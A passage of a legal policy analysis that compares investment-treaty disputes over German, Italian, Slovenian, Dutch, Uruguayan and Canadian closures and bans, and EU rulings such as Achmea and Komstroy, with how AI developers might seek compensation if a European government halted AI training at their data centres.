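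An AI company would conclude from E.ON's defeat that it should challenge a halt in court immediately. But by doing so, it could lose the right to arbitrate under the US–Poland treaty. The ECT allows states to impose a similar restriction, but Germany had not done so, so Vattenfall could pursue both court proceedings and arbitration.

#### The Constitutional Court's rulings

RWE, E.ON and Vattenfall also challenged the August law before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it on 6 December 2016. The court ruled that the law was not an expropriation under the German constitution, because the state had not acquired the reactors for itself or anyone else. It also accepted that parliament could speed up the phase-out after Fukushima because the public and its representatives judged the risk differently, even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants.

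The companies won on two narrower points. In 2002 Germany had given each reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce. The closing dates set in 2011 left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use all of these production rights in their own plants, while their competitors could use theirs. The court required the state to correct this and to provide a remedy for money that operators had spent before the moratorium in reliance on the 2010 extension. It did not require compensation for the loss of the extension itself, which was by far the largest benefit the companies had lost.

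Germany's parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, and in September 2020 the Constitutional Court found it inadequate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the law would have needed the European Commission's approval, and that the companies would not have learned the exact amount of compensation until 2023. Vattenfall told the arbitrators about the court's ruling in November 2020, shortly before their second hearing.

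#### The settlement

*Vattenfall Dispute Settled* (Shiralkar, 2021) reports that in March 2021 the government agreed to pay the four operators €2.428 billion in total. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. The companies gave up all their lawsuits, and the phase-out continued. The arbitrators closed the case in November 2021, nine and a half years after it began. Each side paid its own legal costs and half the tribunal's costs.

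Vattenfall got about 30% of what it had claimed, but the arbitrators never ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty. The case therefore leaves open whether a shutdown after a foreign accident is an expropriation or unfair treatment, and whether the police powers doctrine would excuse it. In their closing order, the arbitrators wrote that the dispute was about whether owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closed their plants early, and had never been about whether Germany should have nuclear plants.

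The payment is also poor evidence that the treaty claim was strong. RWE, a German company with no treaty claim here, was paid the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour for its unusable production rights as Vattenfall, which received more because it had more of these rights. Vattenfall called the sum a conservative implementation of the German court decisions. The pending arbitration may have made the government more generous to all four companies, but nothing in the terms shows this.

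The case shows that a company may not need a treaty to challenge a halt. The German subsidiary of an American AI company could make the same constitutional complaint as RWE. If a German halt left one developer unable to use its permitted computing capacity while a rival could use all of its own, it would raise the issue on which RWE and Vattenfall won.

### Italy's ban on drilling near the coast

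In August 2014 Rockhopper, a British oil company, bought the companies that owned Ombrina Mare, an oil field in the Adriatic a few kilometres off the coast of Abruzzo. Italy had banned drilling near the coast in 2010 but in 2012 exempted projects with pending applications, including Ombrina Mare. In December 2015 parliament removed the exemption, with effect from 1 January 2016. The government refused a production licence for the field a few weeks later.

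Rockhopper filed its claim in 2017, after Italy had left the ECT, and relied on the sunset clause. In August 2022 the tribunal found an unlawful expropriation, concluding that Rockhopper had acquired a right to the licence by the time the project passed its environmental assessment in 2015. The case summary *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc* records an award of €184 million plus €6.7 million for decommissioning, with interest. The company had paid about €36 million for the business, so the award was more than five times the price. The award could be that large because arbitrators value the profits a project would have made, and oil prices had changed since the purchase.

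According to *The Rockhopper Annulment*, the tribunal left open whether Italy had treated Rockhopper unfairly because it thought the expropriation finding was enough to decide the case. So even before its annulment, the award gave no guidance on what an investor may expect from a state that changes its policy twice in five years.

On 2 June 2025 an ICSID committee annulled the whole award because the tribunal had not been properly constituted. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the arbitrator Rockhopper appointed had not disclosed that an Italian court had convicted him of a crime decades earlier and that he was later acquitted. Italy owes nothing under the annulled award, but the committee did not find that the tribunal had been wrong about the drilling ban.

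Rockhopper has since started a new arbitration against Italy, so the outcome is open again. It will also receive €31 million from an insurance policy against annulment that it took out in October 2024 (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment*, 2026). The payout nearly equals what Rockhopper paid for the business. The institute, a think tank critical of investment arbitration, sees such policies as a growing trend.

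### Slovenia's ban on fracking

Another British company, Ascent Resources, recently lost a case about a similar ban. It wanted to extract gas at Petišovci in eastern Slovenia by fracking, which forces liquid into rock to release the gas. In March 2019 the Slovenian environment agency decided the project needed a full environmental assessment, and an administrative court agreed. Slovenia banned fracking completely in May 2022, according to the Slovenian news report *Arbitraža zavrnila skoraj 600-milijonsko tožbo britanske družbe proti Sloveniji*.

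Ascent claimed €598.7 million from Slovenia over its fracking ban. The tribunal accepted jurisdiction but, on 7 July 2026, rejected all of the claims on the merits (Simson, 2026, *Slovenia Defeats $684M Claim Over Fracking Ban*). It ordered Ascent to pay €3 million towards Slovenia's costs.

Rockhopper had passed its environmental assessment when the ban came, while Ascent had been told to carry one out. A plausible lesson for AI is that a developer with a finished approval is in a much stronger position than one whose application is still under review. At present most AI developers in Europe have neither an approval nor a pending application, because the law doesn't require a licence to train a model. They might argue that they had a right to continue because they needed no approval, and a government would answer that it had never promised them anything.

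### The Dutch ban on coal power

In December 2019 the Netherlands banned the use of coal to generate electricity. The ban forced the oldest plant to stop almost immediately but let the newest plants burn coal until the end of 2029. RWE and Uniper, another German energy company, had each opened a large coal plant there only a few years earlier. The law allowed them to convert the plants to other fuels, such as biomass. The Dutch government offered the companies no compensation because it considered a ten-year transition sufficient.

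In 2021, RWE filed an ECT claim for €1.4 billion and Uniper filed one for roughly €1 billion. Uniper dropped its case as a condition of its rescue by the German government in 2022, after Russia's cuts to gas deliveries had brought the company close to collapse. Germany's highest civil court declared RWE's case impermissible under EU law, and Law360's *Investors’ $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that the investors and the Netherlands then discontinued the arbitration.

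Neither withdrawal was related to the merits of the coal ban, and only Dutch judges ruled on the ban. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague rejected the companies' claims for compensation. It found that they could have foreseen a restriction on coal when they invested and that the transition period gave them time to limit their losses. The judgment would not have bound arbitrators, but it is still the best evidence of how a long transition period affects a claim, although a government that must act within days cannot offer one.

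### The Groningen gas field

The Groningen field in the north of the Netherlands was one of Europe's largest sources of gas. Shell and ExxonMobil each own half of NAM, which operated it. Decades of extraction caused earthquakes that damaged many thousands of homes. In March 2018 the Dutch government announced that it would end production by 2030. It later brought the date forward, and regular production stopped on 1 October 2023. The danger was better documented than in any other closure discussed here, and the companies had more than five years' notice.

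ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary filed an ECT claim on 30 September 2024. According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2026), ExxonMobil is challenging more than forty demands for payment that the Dutch state has sent to NAM. They cover repairs, the strengthening of buildings, lost house value, emotional distress and the state's cost of handling claims. NAM has paid €3.96 billion of this under protest. *ExxonMobil sues Dutch government over gas field closure* (Hodgson, 2024) instead described the ECT claim as being over the closure of the gas field, and several advocacy groups still do.

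The company says the state has been generous with NAM's money. It argues, for example, that the state presumed earthquake damage across far too large an area, and that a scientifically drawn boundary would exclude over 75% of the properties. It also objects to compensating owners for lost value when they had never tried to sell their homes. The Netherlands disputes all of the claims. On 4 February 2026 the tribunal decided to hear liability first and leave the calculation of damages for later. It has not yet ruled on jurisdiction, including the intra-EU objection.

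ExxonMobil did not claim for the gas left underground, probably because it and Shell had agreed with the state in 2018 not to seek compensation for it. A government overview published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), lists three separate arbitrations under contracts, one of them about that agreement.

Shell followed with an ECT claim on 23 December 2025. The claim is extra-EU because Shell plc is a British company, and it relies on the sunset clause because both countries have left the treaty. The Climate Litigation Database links the claim to the decision to phase out gas extraction. Similar descriptions of ExxonMobil's claim turned out to be misleading, so Shell's claim may not be a test of the closure, and this will remain unclear until the pleadings are public.

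In June 2026 a court in Groningen ruled that NAM does not, for now, have to contribute to compensation for the lost value of unsold homes (NL Times, *Court orders new decision on compensation from oil company*, 2026). This is one of the points ExxonMobil wants the arbitrators to decide.

A halt to AI could lead to the same kind of dispute. If an AI system caused widespread damage, the government might shut it down, compensate the victims and charge the developer. The developer might accept the halt but bring a claim over the bill, arguing that its system had caused only some of the damage. The Dutch experience suggests that such a claim could be worth billions and would be easier to win than one over the halt, because the developer wouldn't have to dispute the danger.

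### How these closures compare with an AI halt

The table compares the four closures with the Polish data centre in the earlier example.

| Measure | Time before production had to stop | Duration | Other uses of the asset | Treaty claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | Days for seven reactors, up to 11 years for the last ones | Permanent, after a three-month moratorium | Sale of production rights and parts | Settled for €1.425 billion |
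| Italian drilling ban | Production had not begun | Permanent | Almost none | Award annulled, new claim pending |
| Dutch coal ban | Ten years for the newest plants | Permanent | Biomass and other fuels | Both claims withdrawn |
| Groningen closure | More than five years | Permanent | Almost none | Pending, mainly over the costs of damage |
| AI halt in Poland | Days or none | 12 months or permanent | Other computing work, unless the order forbids it | None |

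Only the German moratorium took effect as quickly as an emergency halt would. It gave the government time to write a law, and its legality depended on the ordinary safety rules that regulators had to follow. The Hesse court rejected urgency as an excuse for skipping a hearing. An AI regulator could probably hear a company within a day or two, and the German experience suggests that it should, even if the outcome is already clear.

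Arbitrators might be more lenient about emergency measures than that court was. Deschide.md's *Republica Moldova, câștig de cauză în litigiul cu Rotalin Gaz Trading* reports that an ECT tribunal recently found no breach in Moldova's regulation of its gas market, including measures taken during the energy crisis. However, those measures allowed the business to keep operating and did not require any plant to close.

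All the closures in the table became permanent, so none of them shows how arbitrators would treat a 12-month halt. If AI chips are competitive for about five years, such a halt would take up a fifth of that time, whereas a reactor that can run for 40 years or more would lose only a small part of its working life. The owner of a data centre could therefore argue that a temporary order did lasting damage, although the building and its power supply would keep most of their value.

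It would help the state if a halted data centre had other uses. The claimants in Vattenfall reduced their claim when the Krümmel company sold production rights to reactors that were still running, and again when it received money for salvaged parts. Arbitrators would expect a data centre's owner to do the same if it could rent the machines to other customers. Such a data centre is more like a coal plant that can burn biomass than a gas field that nobody may use.

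The comparison with an AI halt is weakest on evidence of danger. The Dutch government could point to cracked walls and many recorded earthquakes. Germany could point to the Fukushima accident, in a technology whose failures experts had studied for decades, although its own reactor safety commission had found German plants more robust than Fukushima in some respects. A government that stopped AI training as a precaution might have only test results and disputed expert forecasts. Germany's Constitutional Court gave parliament wide discretion to act on a changed view of a known risk. No tribunal in these cases has decided whether a treaty gives states the same discretion, or whether that discretion covers a harm that has not yet happened anywhere.

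## The Achmea judgment and claims by EU companies against EU states

EU law makes it harder for an American laboratory that owns a German data centre through a Dublin company to sue Germany as an Irish investor. In its 2018 Achmea judgment on a dispute over Slovak health insurance, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that an investor from one member state may not take another member state to arbitration under a treaty between the two. Most arbitrators have refused to follow this ruling, and courts in several countries outside the EU have enforced the resulting awards. An EU company can therefore still win, but it may have trouble collecting the money.

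### Achmea's claim against Slovakia

Slovakia opened its health insurance market to private companies in 2004, the year it joined the EU, and Achmea, part of a Dutch insurance group, set up a subsidiary there. In 2006 Slovakia partly reversed the reform, and a law of October 2007 prohibited private health insurers from distributing their profits. Achmea started arbitration in 2008 under a 1991 treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia, which Slovakia had inherited. The arbitrators sat in Frankfurt and in December 2012 ordered Slovakia to pay €22.1 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Slowakische Republik v Achmea BV* (2018).

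The arbitrators awarded damages even though the Slovak ban was temporary. The country's constitutional court found the ban unconstitutional in January 2011, and insurers could distribute profits again from August that year. The award gives some support to a claim by the owner of a data centre halted for 12 months, although Slovakia had no emergency to cite.

Slovakia asked the German courts to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitration clause had become incompatible with EU law when Slovakia joined the EU. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did not share these doubts but referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. The European Commission and ten governments, including those of Czechia, Poland, Spain and Italy, supported Slovakia. Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland defended the clause. This split roughly matched the governments' experience of such claims,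 many of which Dutch and German companies had brought, some against Slovakia's supporters. According to the Court's press release, *The arbitration clause in the Agreement between the Netherlands and Slovakia* (2018), 196 investment treaties were then in force between member states.

### The three steps of the judgment

The Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a national court that is unsure about a rule of EU law can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Article 344 forbids member states to settle disputes about the EU treaties by any method those treaties do not provide.

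The Court first considered whether the arbitrators might have to interpret EU law. Achmea argued that they only had to decide whether Slovakia had broken the investment treaty, but that treaty required them to take account of the law in force in Slovakia and of other agreements between the two countries. EU law falls into both categories, because it applies inside every member state and comes from a treaty between them. The arbitrators could therefore have to rule on EU law, particularly on freedom of establishment and free movement of capital. An AI halt would raise the same problem, since the government and the owner would probably disagree about whether the AI Act allowed the order.

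The arbitrators could not have referred such a question to the Court, because only a court or tribunal "of a Member State" may do so. The Court had once accepted a Portuguese arbitral tribunal for tax disputes, because it belonged to a system set up by Portugal's constitution. It had also accepted the Benelux Court, whose rulings are a step in cases before the national courts. Achmea's arbitrators had no such link to the Dutch or Slovak courts, and one of the main reasons for using arbitrators was to avoid those courts.

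The remaining safeguard was review by a national court, which could refer a question to the Court, but the Court found this inadequate. The award was final, and the arbitrators chose their own seat, which determined whose courts could review it. German law then allowed review only on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy. The Court accepts limited review in commercial arbitration, where two companies have freely chosen to arbitrate. It did not accept the same limits in Achmea's case, because two states had used a treaty to remove a whole class of disputes from their own courts.

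This last step is open to criticism because the safeguard had worked. A German court reviewing the award had referred the question to the Court in Luxembourg. The Court replied that German review was possible only because the arbitrators had chosen Frankfurt as the seat, and that they could have chosen a city outside the EU. A later EU decision gives the underlying principle that the mere risk of a conflict is enough to make an international agreement incompatible with EU law.

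Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the award aside in October 2018, ten years after Achmea had filed its claim.

### Komstroy and PL Holdings

The barrister Victor Steinmetz writes in *European law and investment treaties* (2026) that some lawyers hoped the ruling concerned only the wording of the Dutch–Slovak treaty. The ECT in particular seemed different, because the EU itself had joined it along with many non-EU countries.

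The Court rejected this distinction in *Komstroy* in September 2021. A Ukrainian company had sold electricity to Moldova and won an award for unpaid debts. Neither country was in the EU, but the arbitrators had sat in Paris, so the case reached a French court, which asked the Court of Justice what counts as an investment under the ECT. The Court also said that the treaty's arbitration clause, Article 26, does not apply between a member state and an investor from another member state. This point did not affect the Ukrainian company's claim, but courts in the EU have followed it.

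In *PL Holdings*, decided the next month, a Luxembourg company had won an award against Poland after the Polish authorities forced it to sell its shares in a bank. Poland had been slow to object to the arbitration, and the company argued that this delay had created a new agreement to arbitrate, independent of the treaty. The Court held that such an agreement is invalid if it has the same content as the invalid treaty clause. It also held that member states must challenge these arbitrations and that their courts must set the awards aside.

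So if Germany halted an Irish company's data centre, it could not appease the owner by agreeing to arbitrate on the usual treaty terms. It could still negotiate a settlement or pay compensation under German law. An arbitration clause in a contract between the state and the owner might also be invalid. Greece's highest administrative court has applied the Court of Justice's reasoning to a clause in a concession contract, although Steinmetz notes that the Court of Justice has tried to distinguish contracts from treaties.

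### The agreements of 2020 and 2026

Twenty-three member states agreed in May 2020 to terminate their investment treaties with each other, along with the sunset clauses. The agreement took effect that August. It requires a state facing an intra-EU claim to tell the arbitrators about *Achmea*, and to ask the competent courts, including courts outside the EU, to annul any award or refuse to enforce it.

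The member states could not terminate the ECT in the same way without affecting parties such as Japan and Switzerland, so they decided to agree on what it means. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Energy Charter Treaty* describes a declaration that 26 of them and the EU signed in June 2024. The same number of member states signed a binding agreement on 18 February 2026. Hungary is the only member state missing from the list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2026 for Germany and Sweden, in July for France and in September for Bulgaria.

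Mondaq reports that, under the agreement, Article 26 cannot and never could be a basis for intra-EU arbitration, and the sunset clause has no effect between member states. In these governments' view, the sunset clause, which keeps Germany open to claims until 2043, therefore protects only investors from outside the EU.

The European Commission wanted such an agreement because it might influence arbitrators. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of a later agreement between its parties about its meaning. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2025) thinks this gives the Court's case law the force of an agreed interpretation. An investor has two good replies. First, the Convention refers to an agreement between "the parties", and the ECT's other parties have not joined this one. Second, a government that offered to arbitrate in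 the 1990s should not be able to declare, after an investor has accepted, that the offer never existed. Arbitrators may therefore give the agreement little weight, especially in cases already under way.

### Why most arbitrators continued

The tribunal in Vattenfall's case over the German nuclear phase-out was among the first to consider *Achmea*. Germany and the Commission argued that the judgment had removed the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in a decision of 31 August 2018.

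The tribunal reasoned that its power came from the ECT and the ICSID Convention, which it had to read according to the international rules on interpreting treaties. The ECT gives the right to arbitrate to an investor of "another Contracting Party", and Sweden and Germany were both contracting parties. The text makes no exception for disputes within the EU, although the drafters knew how to write exceptions and had included one for the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. The tribunal also relied on Article 16 of the ECT, under which another treaty cannot take away a more favourable right to settle disputes, so the investor could rely on the ECT even if EU law conflicted with it.

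The arbitrators added that *Achmea* concerned a treaty between two member states and did not mention the ECT. *Komstroy* has since made that point obsolete, but their other points do not depend on it. Most later tribunals have also kept jurisdiction, usually because they do not consider the Court's decisions binding on them.

By contrast, the tribunal in *Green Power v Spain* unanimously held in June 2022 that it had no jurisdiction. Two Danish companies had invested in Spanish solar power and claimed under the ECT after Spain cut its subsidies. The tribunal declined jurisdiction largely because the arbitration had its seat in Stockholm. The law of the seat governs whether an arbitration agreement is valid, and Swedish law includes EU law. Under EU law, which takes priority over other treaties between member states, Spain could not have offered to arbitrate with a Danish company.

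ICSID arbitrations have no legal seat in this sense, which helps explain why ICSID tribunals have rarely followed *Green Power*. The decision gives investors a reason to choose ICSID where the treaty allows it, or otherwise to choose a seat outside the EU. Steinmetz gives similar advice. But an investor who avoids EU law during the arbitration may still be subject to it afterwards.

### Court orders against pending claims

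German procedural law lets a party ask a court to declare an arbitration inadmissible, as long as it asks before the arbitrators take office. In July 2023 the Federal Court of Justice applied the reasoning of *Achmea* to ICSID tribunals and allowed such requests in intra-EU ICSID cases, even though the ICSID Convention excludes national courts from these proceedings.

This ruling led to the end of RWE's claim over the Dutch coal ban. It also covered a case much closer to the Dublin example, in which Mainstream Renewable Power, an Irish company, had sued Germany over planned wind farms in the North Sea. Germany obtained a declaration that the arbitration was inadmissible. Such a declaration does not bind ICSID arbitrators, who can continue, but the company knows in advance that no German court will enforce the award.

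Dutch courts have gone further and acted against the investor itself. LC Corp, a Dutch holding company, had brought an arbitration claim against Poland in London under the Dutch–Polish treaty. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that pursuing the claim was unlawful under Dutch law and ordered the company to stop or face a daily penalty. The court accepted that the arbitrators could decide on their own jurisdiction, but it had power over LC Corp because the company was Dutch. An American group that uses a Dutch or Irish company to obtain treaty rights therefore also subjects that company to courts that must apply *Achmea*.

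### Collecting an award inside the EU

A state that loses an arbitration often pays voluntarily. EU law forbids member states to do so in intra-EU cases, so the investor has to find a court that will enforce the award, and it will probably not find one in the EU.

Swedish courts have annulled an ECT award against Spain and the awards in *PL Holdings*. Luxembourg's highest court gave EU law priority over the ICSID Convention and therefore refused to enforce an ICSID award against Romania. The rule can also disadvantage a state that wins. After an investor lost one ECT case, the arbitrators ordered it to pay the state's costs, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce that order because the arbitrators had wrongly accepted jurisdiction.

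### Collecting an award in London and Washington

On 4 March 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on two ICSID awards, €101 million against Spain and US$125 million against Zimbabwe. Both states argued that they were immune from proceedings in English courts. Mondaq reports that the court rejected this argument and held that a state that accepts the ICSID Convention's duty to enforce awards also agrees that foreign courts may enforce awards against it. The High Court had earlier dismissed Spain's argument based on *Achmea*, holding that EU law does not override the Convention in the United Kingdom.

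Courts in Australia and Switzerland have taken a similar view of intra-EU awards against Spain. In August 2025 the Federal Court of Australia held that four of them were enforceable.

The American litigation involves three awards against Spain, of €290 million, €41 million and €26.5 million, all over cuts to renewable energy subsidies. Foreign states are normally immune from suit in the United States, but not from suits to enforce awards made under an arbitration agreement. Spain argued that it had never had a valid agreement with EU companies. Two judges in Washington reached opposite conclusions. In August 2024 the federal appeals court there held that the ECT itself was the agreement, and that whether it covered EU investors was a question of its scope, which American law allows arbitrators to decide. It therefore let all three cases proceed without deciding whether Spain was right about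 EU law.

Spain asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, and the European Commission (2025) filed a brief supporting Spain. The court then asked for the US government's opinion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) disagreed with the appeals court, arguing that judges should decide for themselves whether a state has agreed to arbitrate with a particular company. But it advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, since Spain would probably lose anyway. It argued that Spain had given its "unconditional consent" in the ECT, and that under the Vienna Convention a state cannot use its internal law to excuse breaking a treaty. The second argument is weaker than the first, because the Court of Justice held in *Achmea* that EU law is also an international agreement between the member states, and so more than Spain's internal law.

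On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Spain's appeal, without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2026). The court did not rule on the merits, so it did not endorse the appeals court's reasoning, declare the awards valid or order Spain to pay. The appeals court's 2024 decision still binds the federal trial court in Washington, where an investor may file any suit against a foreign state, but appeals courts elsewhere in the country can disagree. *Sovereign Immunity in Flux*, an analysis by the American law firm AGG, lists similar cases pending in Washington against Italy, Croatia, Poland and Bulgaria.

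ICSID tribunals issued the awards in the British case and in most of the American ones. Other awards depend on the New York Convention for enforcement, and Steinmetz thinks its public-policy exception may leave more room for arguments based on *Achmea*.

### Recognition and seizure

Recognition gives an award the status of a local judgment, but the state may still refuse to pay. The investor then has to ask for execution, meaning the seizure and sale of the state's property, and Article 55 of the ICSID Convention preserves states' immunity at that stage. The UK Supreme Court applied this distinction to Spain, which lost its immunity from recognition but not from execution.

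In Britain and the United States, a state's creditors can generally seize only property that it uses for commercial purposes. State-owned companies are usually separate legal entities, so their assets are hard for creditors to seize. According to AGG, the search for Spanish assets in the United States has included subpoenas about entities linked to Spain's national football team. A government that halted AI development could lose in arbitration and again in the London courts and still not pay for years, though interest would normally continue to accrue.

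### When state-aid law forbids payment

The state-aid rules can stop even a member state that wants to pay, as the long dispute over *Micula v Romania* shows.

The brothers Ioan and Viorel Micula, who are Swedish citizens, built food factories in a poor region of Romania that offered investors tax and customs exemptions. Romania withdrew the main exemptions in 2005 to meet EU rules before it joined. In December 2013 an ICSID tribunal awarded the investors compensation worth about €178 million with interest. The Commission decided in 2015 that payment would give the investors the advantages that EU rules forbade, and ordered Romania to stop paying and recover what it had already paid. The investors objected that the withdrawal came before Romania joined the EU, but in 2022 the Court of Justice held that the decisive date was that of the award, when Romania was a member. A lower EU court upheld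 the Commission's decision in 2024.

The UK Supreme Court had meanwhile allowed the Miculas to enforce the award in England. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the United Kingdom had broken EU law through this judgment, issued during the transition period after Brexit.

The €101 million award in the British case against Spain has met the same obstacle. The investment group Antin won it in 2018, but in March 2025 the Commission decided that paying it would be illegal state aid. EU law now requires Spain to resist payment, while English law allows the investors to pursue it. According to Euronews' *EU Commission to defend Spain in €106 million US energy lawsuit* (2026), the Commission has also argued in an American court that Spain cannot legally pay Blasket, a company seeking to enforce an award there.

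In July 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into €42 million that an ECT tribunal had awarded to ten solar companies in Romania. It provisionally considers both the award and its payment illegal aid (Micheletti, *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case*, 2026). Romania may not pay while the investigation continues.

All these investors had lost subsidies or tax advantages, and compensation left them roughly where the aid would have. An AI company would mainly claim for lost business. In *Asteris* (1988), the Court of Justice held that damages for harm caused by public authorities are not state aid. The Commission would therefore have a weaker state aid case against an award to an AI company, except for any part that replaced a subsidy, such as a tax reduction on the data centre's electricity. If the award was intra-EU, the Commission could still argue that payments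 ordered by arbitrators without valid jurisdiction are not ordinary damages.

### Two owners of the same German data centre

Suppose Germany orders a halt to AI training at a data centre near Frankfurt. An Irish subsidiary of an American laboratory owns half of the data centre, and a Chinese cloud company owns the other half directly. The two companies lose the same amount because of the order.

The Irish company has no investment treaty to use, because Ireland and Germany have never had one. If they signed one, *Achmea* would make its arbitration clause invalid. Even if the site had a power plant old enough for the ECT to protect, *Komstroy* would block a claim for it. Germany could ask its courts to declare the arbitration inadmissible, as it did with Mainstream. If the arbitrators carried on and ruled against Germany, the company would have to look for German assets in London or Washington.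 Meanwhile, an Irish court might follow the Amsterdam example and order the company to stop, and with hundreds of staff in Dublin, the company could hardly ignore the order.

The Irish company can still sue in the German courts, which can refer questions about the AI Act or freedom of establishment to the Court of Justice. It could also bring a constitutional complaint like the one that led to compensation for RWE. For an intra-EU owner, these are the realistic ways to get compensation and the ones that might lift the halt.

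The Chinese company can go to arbitration under Germany's treaty with China. *Achmea* does not by itself block this claim, because the ruling covers agreements "concluded between Member States". The Court relied partly on the mutual trust that member states owe each other, which does not extend to China. The EU also expressly allows its members to keep their older treaties with other countries. An ICSID award would be enforceable in Germany, and *Achmea* gives a German court no clear reason to refuse enforcement.

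Germany's one remaining serious argument would be that arbitrators under the Chinese treaty might also have to interpret EU law and couldn't refer questions to the Court of Justice either. In 2019 the Court approved the investment court in the EU's agreement with Canada, but only because the agreement lets the judges consider EU law solely as a fact and bars them from questioning the level of public protection that the EU has chosen. Germany's treaty with China contains no such limits, and the Court has never ruled on a treaty of this kind. If it extended *Achmea* to such treaties, the Chinese company could lose the ability to enforce an award in German courts, though probably not its claim before an ICSID tribunal.

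The American owner of the data centre in Poland is in a safer position than the Chinese one. Its claim is also extra-EU, and Article 351 TFEU protects obligations to non-EU countries that a state accepted before joining the EU. Poland's treaty with the United States predates its membership, so Poland would have to defend a halt on the merits.

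## Bans to protect health and the environment in Uruguay, Canada and Mexico

Uruguay restricted cigarette packaging, Canada banned a pesticide, and Mexico refused to renew a hazardous waste landfill's permit. Each government said it was protecting health or the environment, and each faced a treaty claim from a foreign owner. Uruguay and Canada won, and Mexico lost. If Poland had to defend an AI halt on the merits, both sides would probably cite these awards, because they address when a state may harm a business through regulation without compensating its owner.

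### Cigarette packaging in Uruguay

In August 2008 Uruguay's health ministry allowed tobacco companies to sell only one version of each cigarette brand. Uruguay had already banned words such as "light" and "mild", but the ministry thought pack colours still led smokers to believe that some versions were safer. Philip Morris's local company, Abal, kept Marlboro Red and stopped selling Marlboro Gold, Blue and Green. It withdrew seven of its 13 products, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018). In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the health warnings from 50% to 80% of the front and back of each pack.

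Abal and two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group brought a claim under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. They wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules and pay for their losses so far, or else pay at least US$22.3 million. The arbitrators dismissed every claim in their July 2016 award, ICSID's *Philip Morris Brands Sàrl, Philip Morris Products S.A. and Abal Hermanos S.A* (2016).

The expropriation claim failed because Abal still had a valuable business. The law firm note *Highlights and Implications of ICSID Tribunal Arbitral Award Against Subsidiaries of PMI* (Crowell & Moring, 2016) explains that the tribunal compared the loss with everything Philip Morris owned in Uruguay, rather than looking at each brand separately. The tribunal also held that the rules were a valid use of the state's police powers.

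Philip Morris called the rules arbitrary, and therefore unfair, because Uruguay had not studied whether they would work. It was largely true that Uruguay had not studied the one-version rule. No other country had such a rule, the ministry had done no detailed research on its effects, and few records of the relevant meetings existed. The arbitrators nevertheless found the rule reasonable. They relied on submissions from the World Health Organization (WHO) and its regional office for the Americas, and on a 2006 American judgment that tobacco companies had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes. In their view, a country with limited means could use the evidence behind the WHO's tobacco control treaty instead of producing its own. They also judged the rule by what Uruguay knew when the rule was adopted, so they didn't have to decide whether it had reduced smoking.

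A government that halted AI training could use most of this reasoning. It could defend a measure that no other country had tried, rely on foreign research, and justify the halt even if the danger later proved smaller than feared. But the arbitrators also stressed the strong scientific consensus that tobacco kills. Experts disagree about the dangers of AI training, and no treaty requires governments to restrict it, so arbitrators might defer less to the government's judgment.

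One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, whom Philip Morris had appointed, thought the one-version rule was unfair. Companies could get around it with "alibi brands", which had new names but similar colours and designs. According to IPKat (2016), a blog on intellectual property, Born argued that these brands had exactly the results that the rule was meant to prevent. The majority replied that a new kind of rule may well cover too much or too little. Born also objected that the majority had given Uruguay a "margin of appreciation", leeway that the European Court of Human Rights allows governments but that the investment treaty did not mention. An AI halt in a single country would be open to Born's first objection if the developer could move its training run abroad.

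IISD reports that the arbitrators ordered Philip Morris to pay the full cost of the arbitration and US$7 million of Uruguay's legal expenses. Uruguay had to pay the rest of its expenses for the case, which lasted more than six years.

### A pesticide ban in Canada

Lindane, an insecticide, had been on the Canadian market since 1938, and the American company Chemtura sold it for treating canola seed. Canada's pesticide regulator began a special review in March 1999. In late 2001 it concluded that lindane posed a risk to workers who handled the seed, and in February 2002 it cancelled Chemtura's registrations. Chemtura brought a claim under NAFTA, the trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States.

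Chemtura said Canada's real reason for acting against lindane was trade, because the United States had threatened to keep out Canadian canola seed treated with it. The arbitrators found no bad faith. Canada had promised in a 1998 agreement on air pollution to reassess lindane. The award, *Chemtura Corporation v. Government of Canada* (2010), lists bans or restrictions on lindane in more than 20 other countries.

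The scientists disagreed about how cautious Canada should have been. The regulator had used a safety factor of 1,000, which included an extra factor of ten for uncertainty. An independent review board later found this extra factor unjustified and recommended that the regulator consider a lower one. Canada's expert witness replied that about half of the exposure estimates would have failed even with a safety factor of 300. The regulator then re-evaluated lindane and reached the same conclusion. The arbitrators did not try to settle the scientific question, and Chemtura agreed that this was not their job. It was enough for them that the regulator had acted in good faith and that its conclusions were within the range of acceptable science.

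Chemtura's expropriation claim failed because lindane was a small part of its Canadian business. Canada's expert put lindane's share at about 10% of sales, and Chemtura's expert put it at 17.6% of net sales before the ban. Chemtura kept control of its Canadian company, whose sales dipped in 2002 and then grew again. The arbitrators added that the ban was a valid use of police powers, so it would not have been an expropriation even if the loss had been larger.

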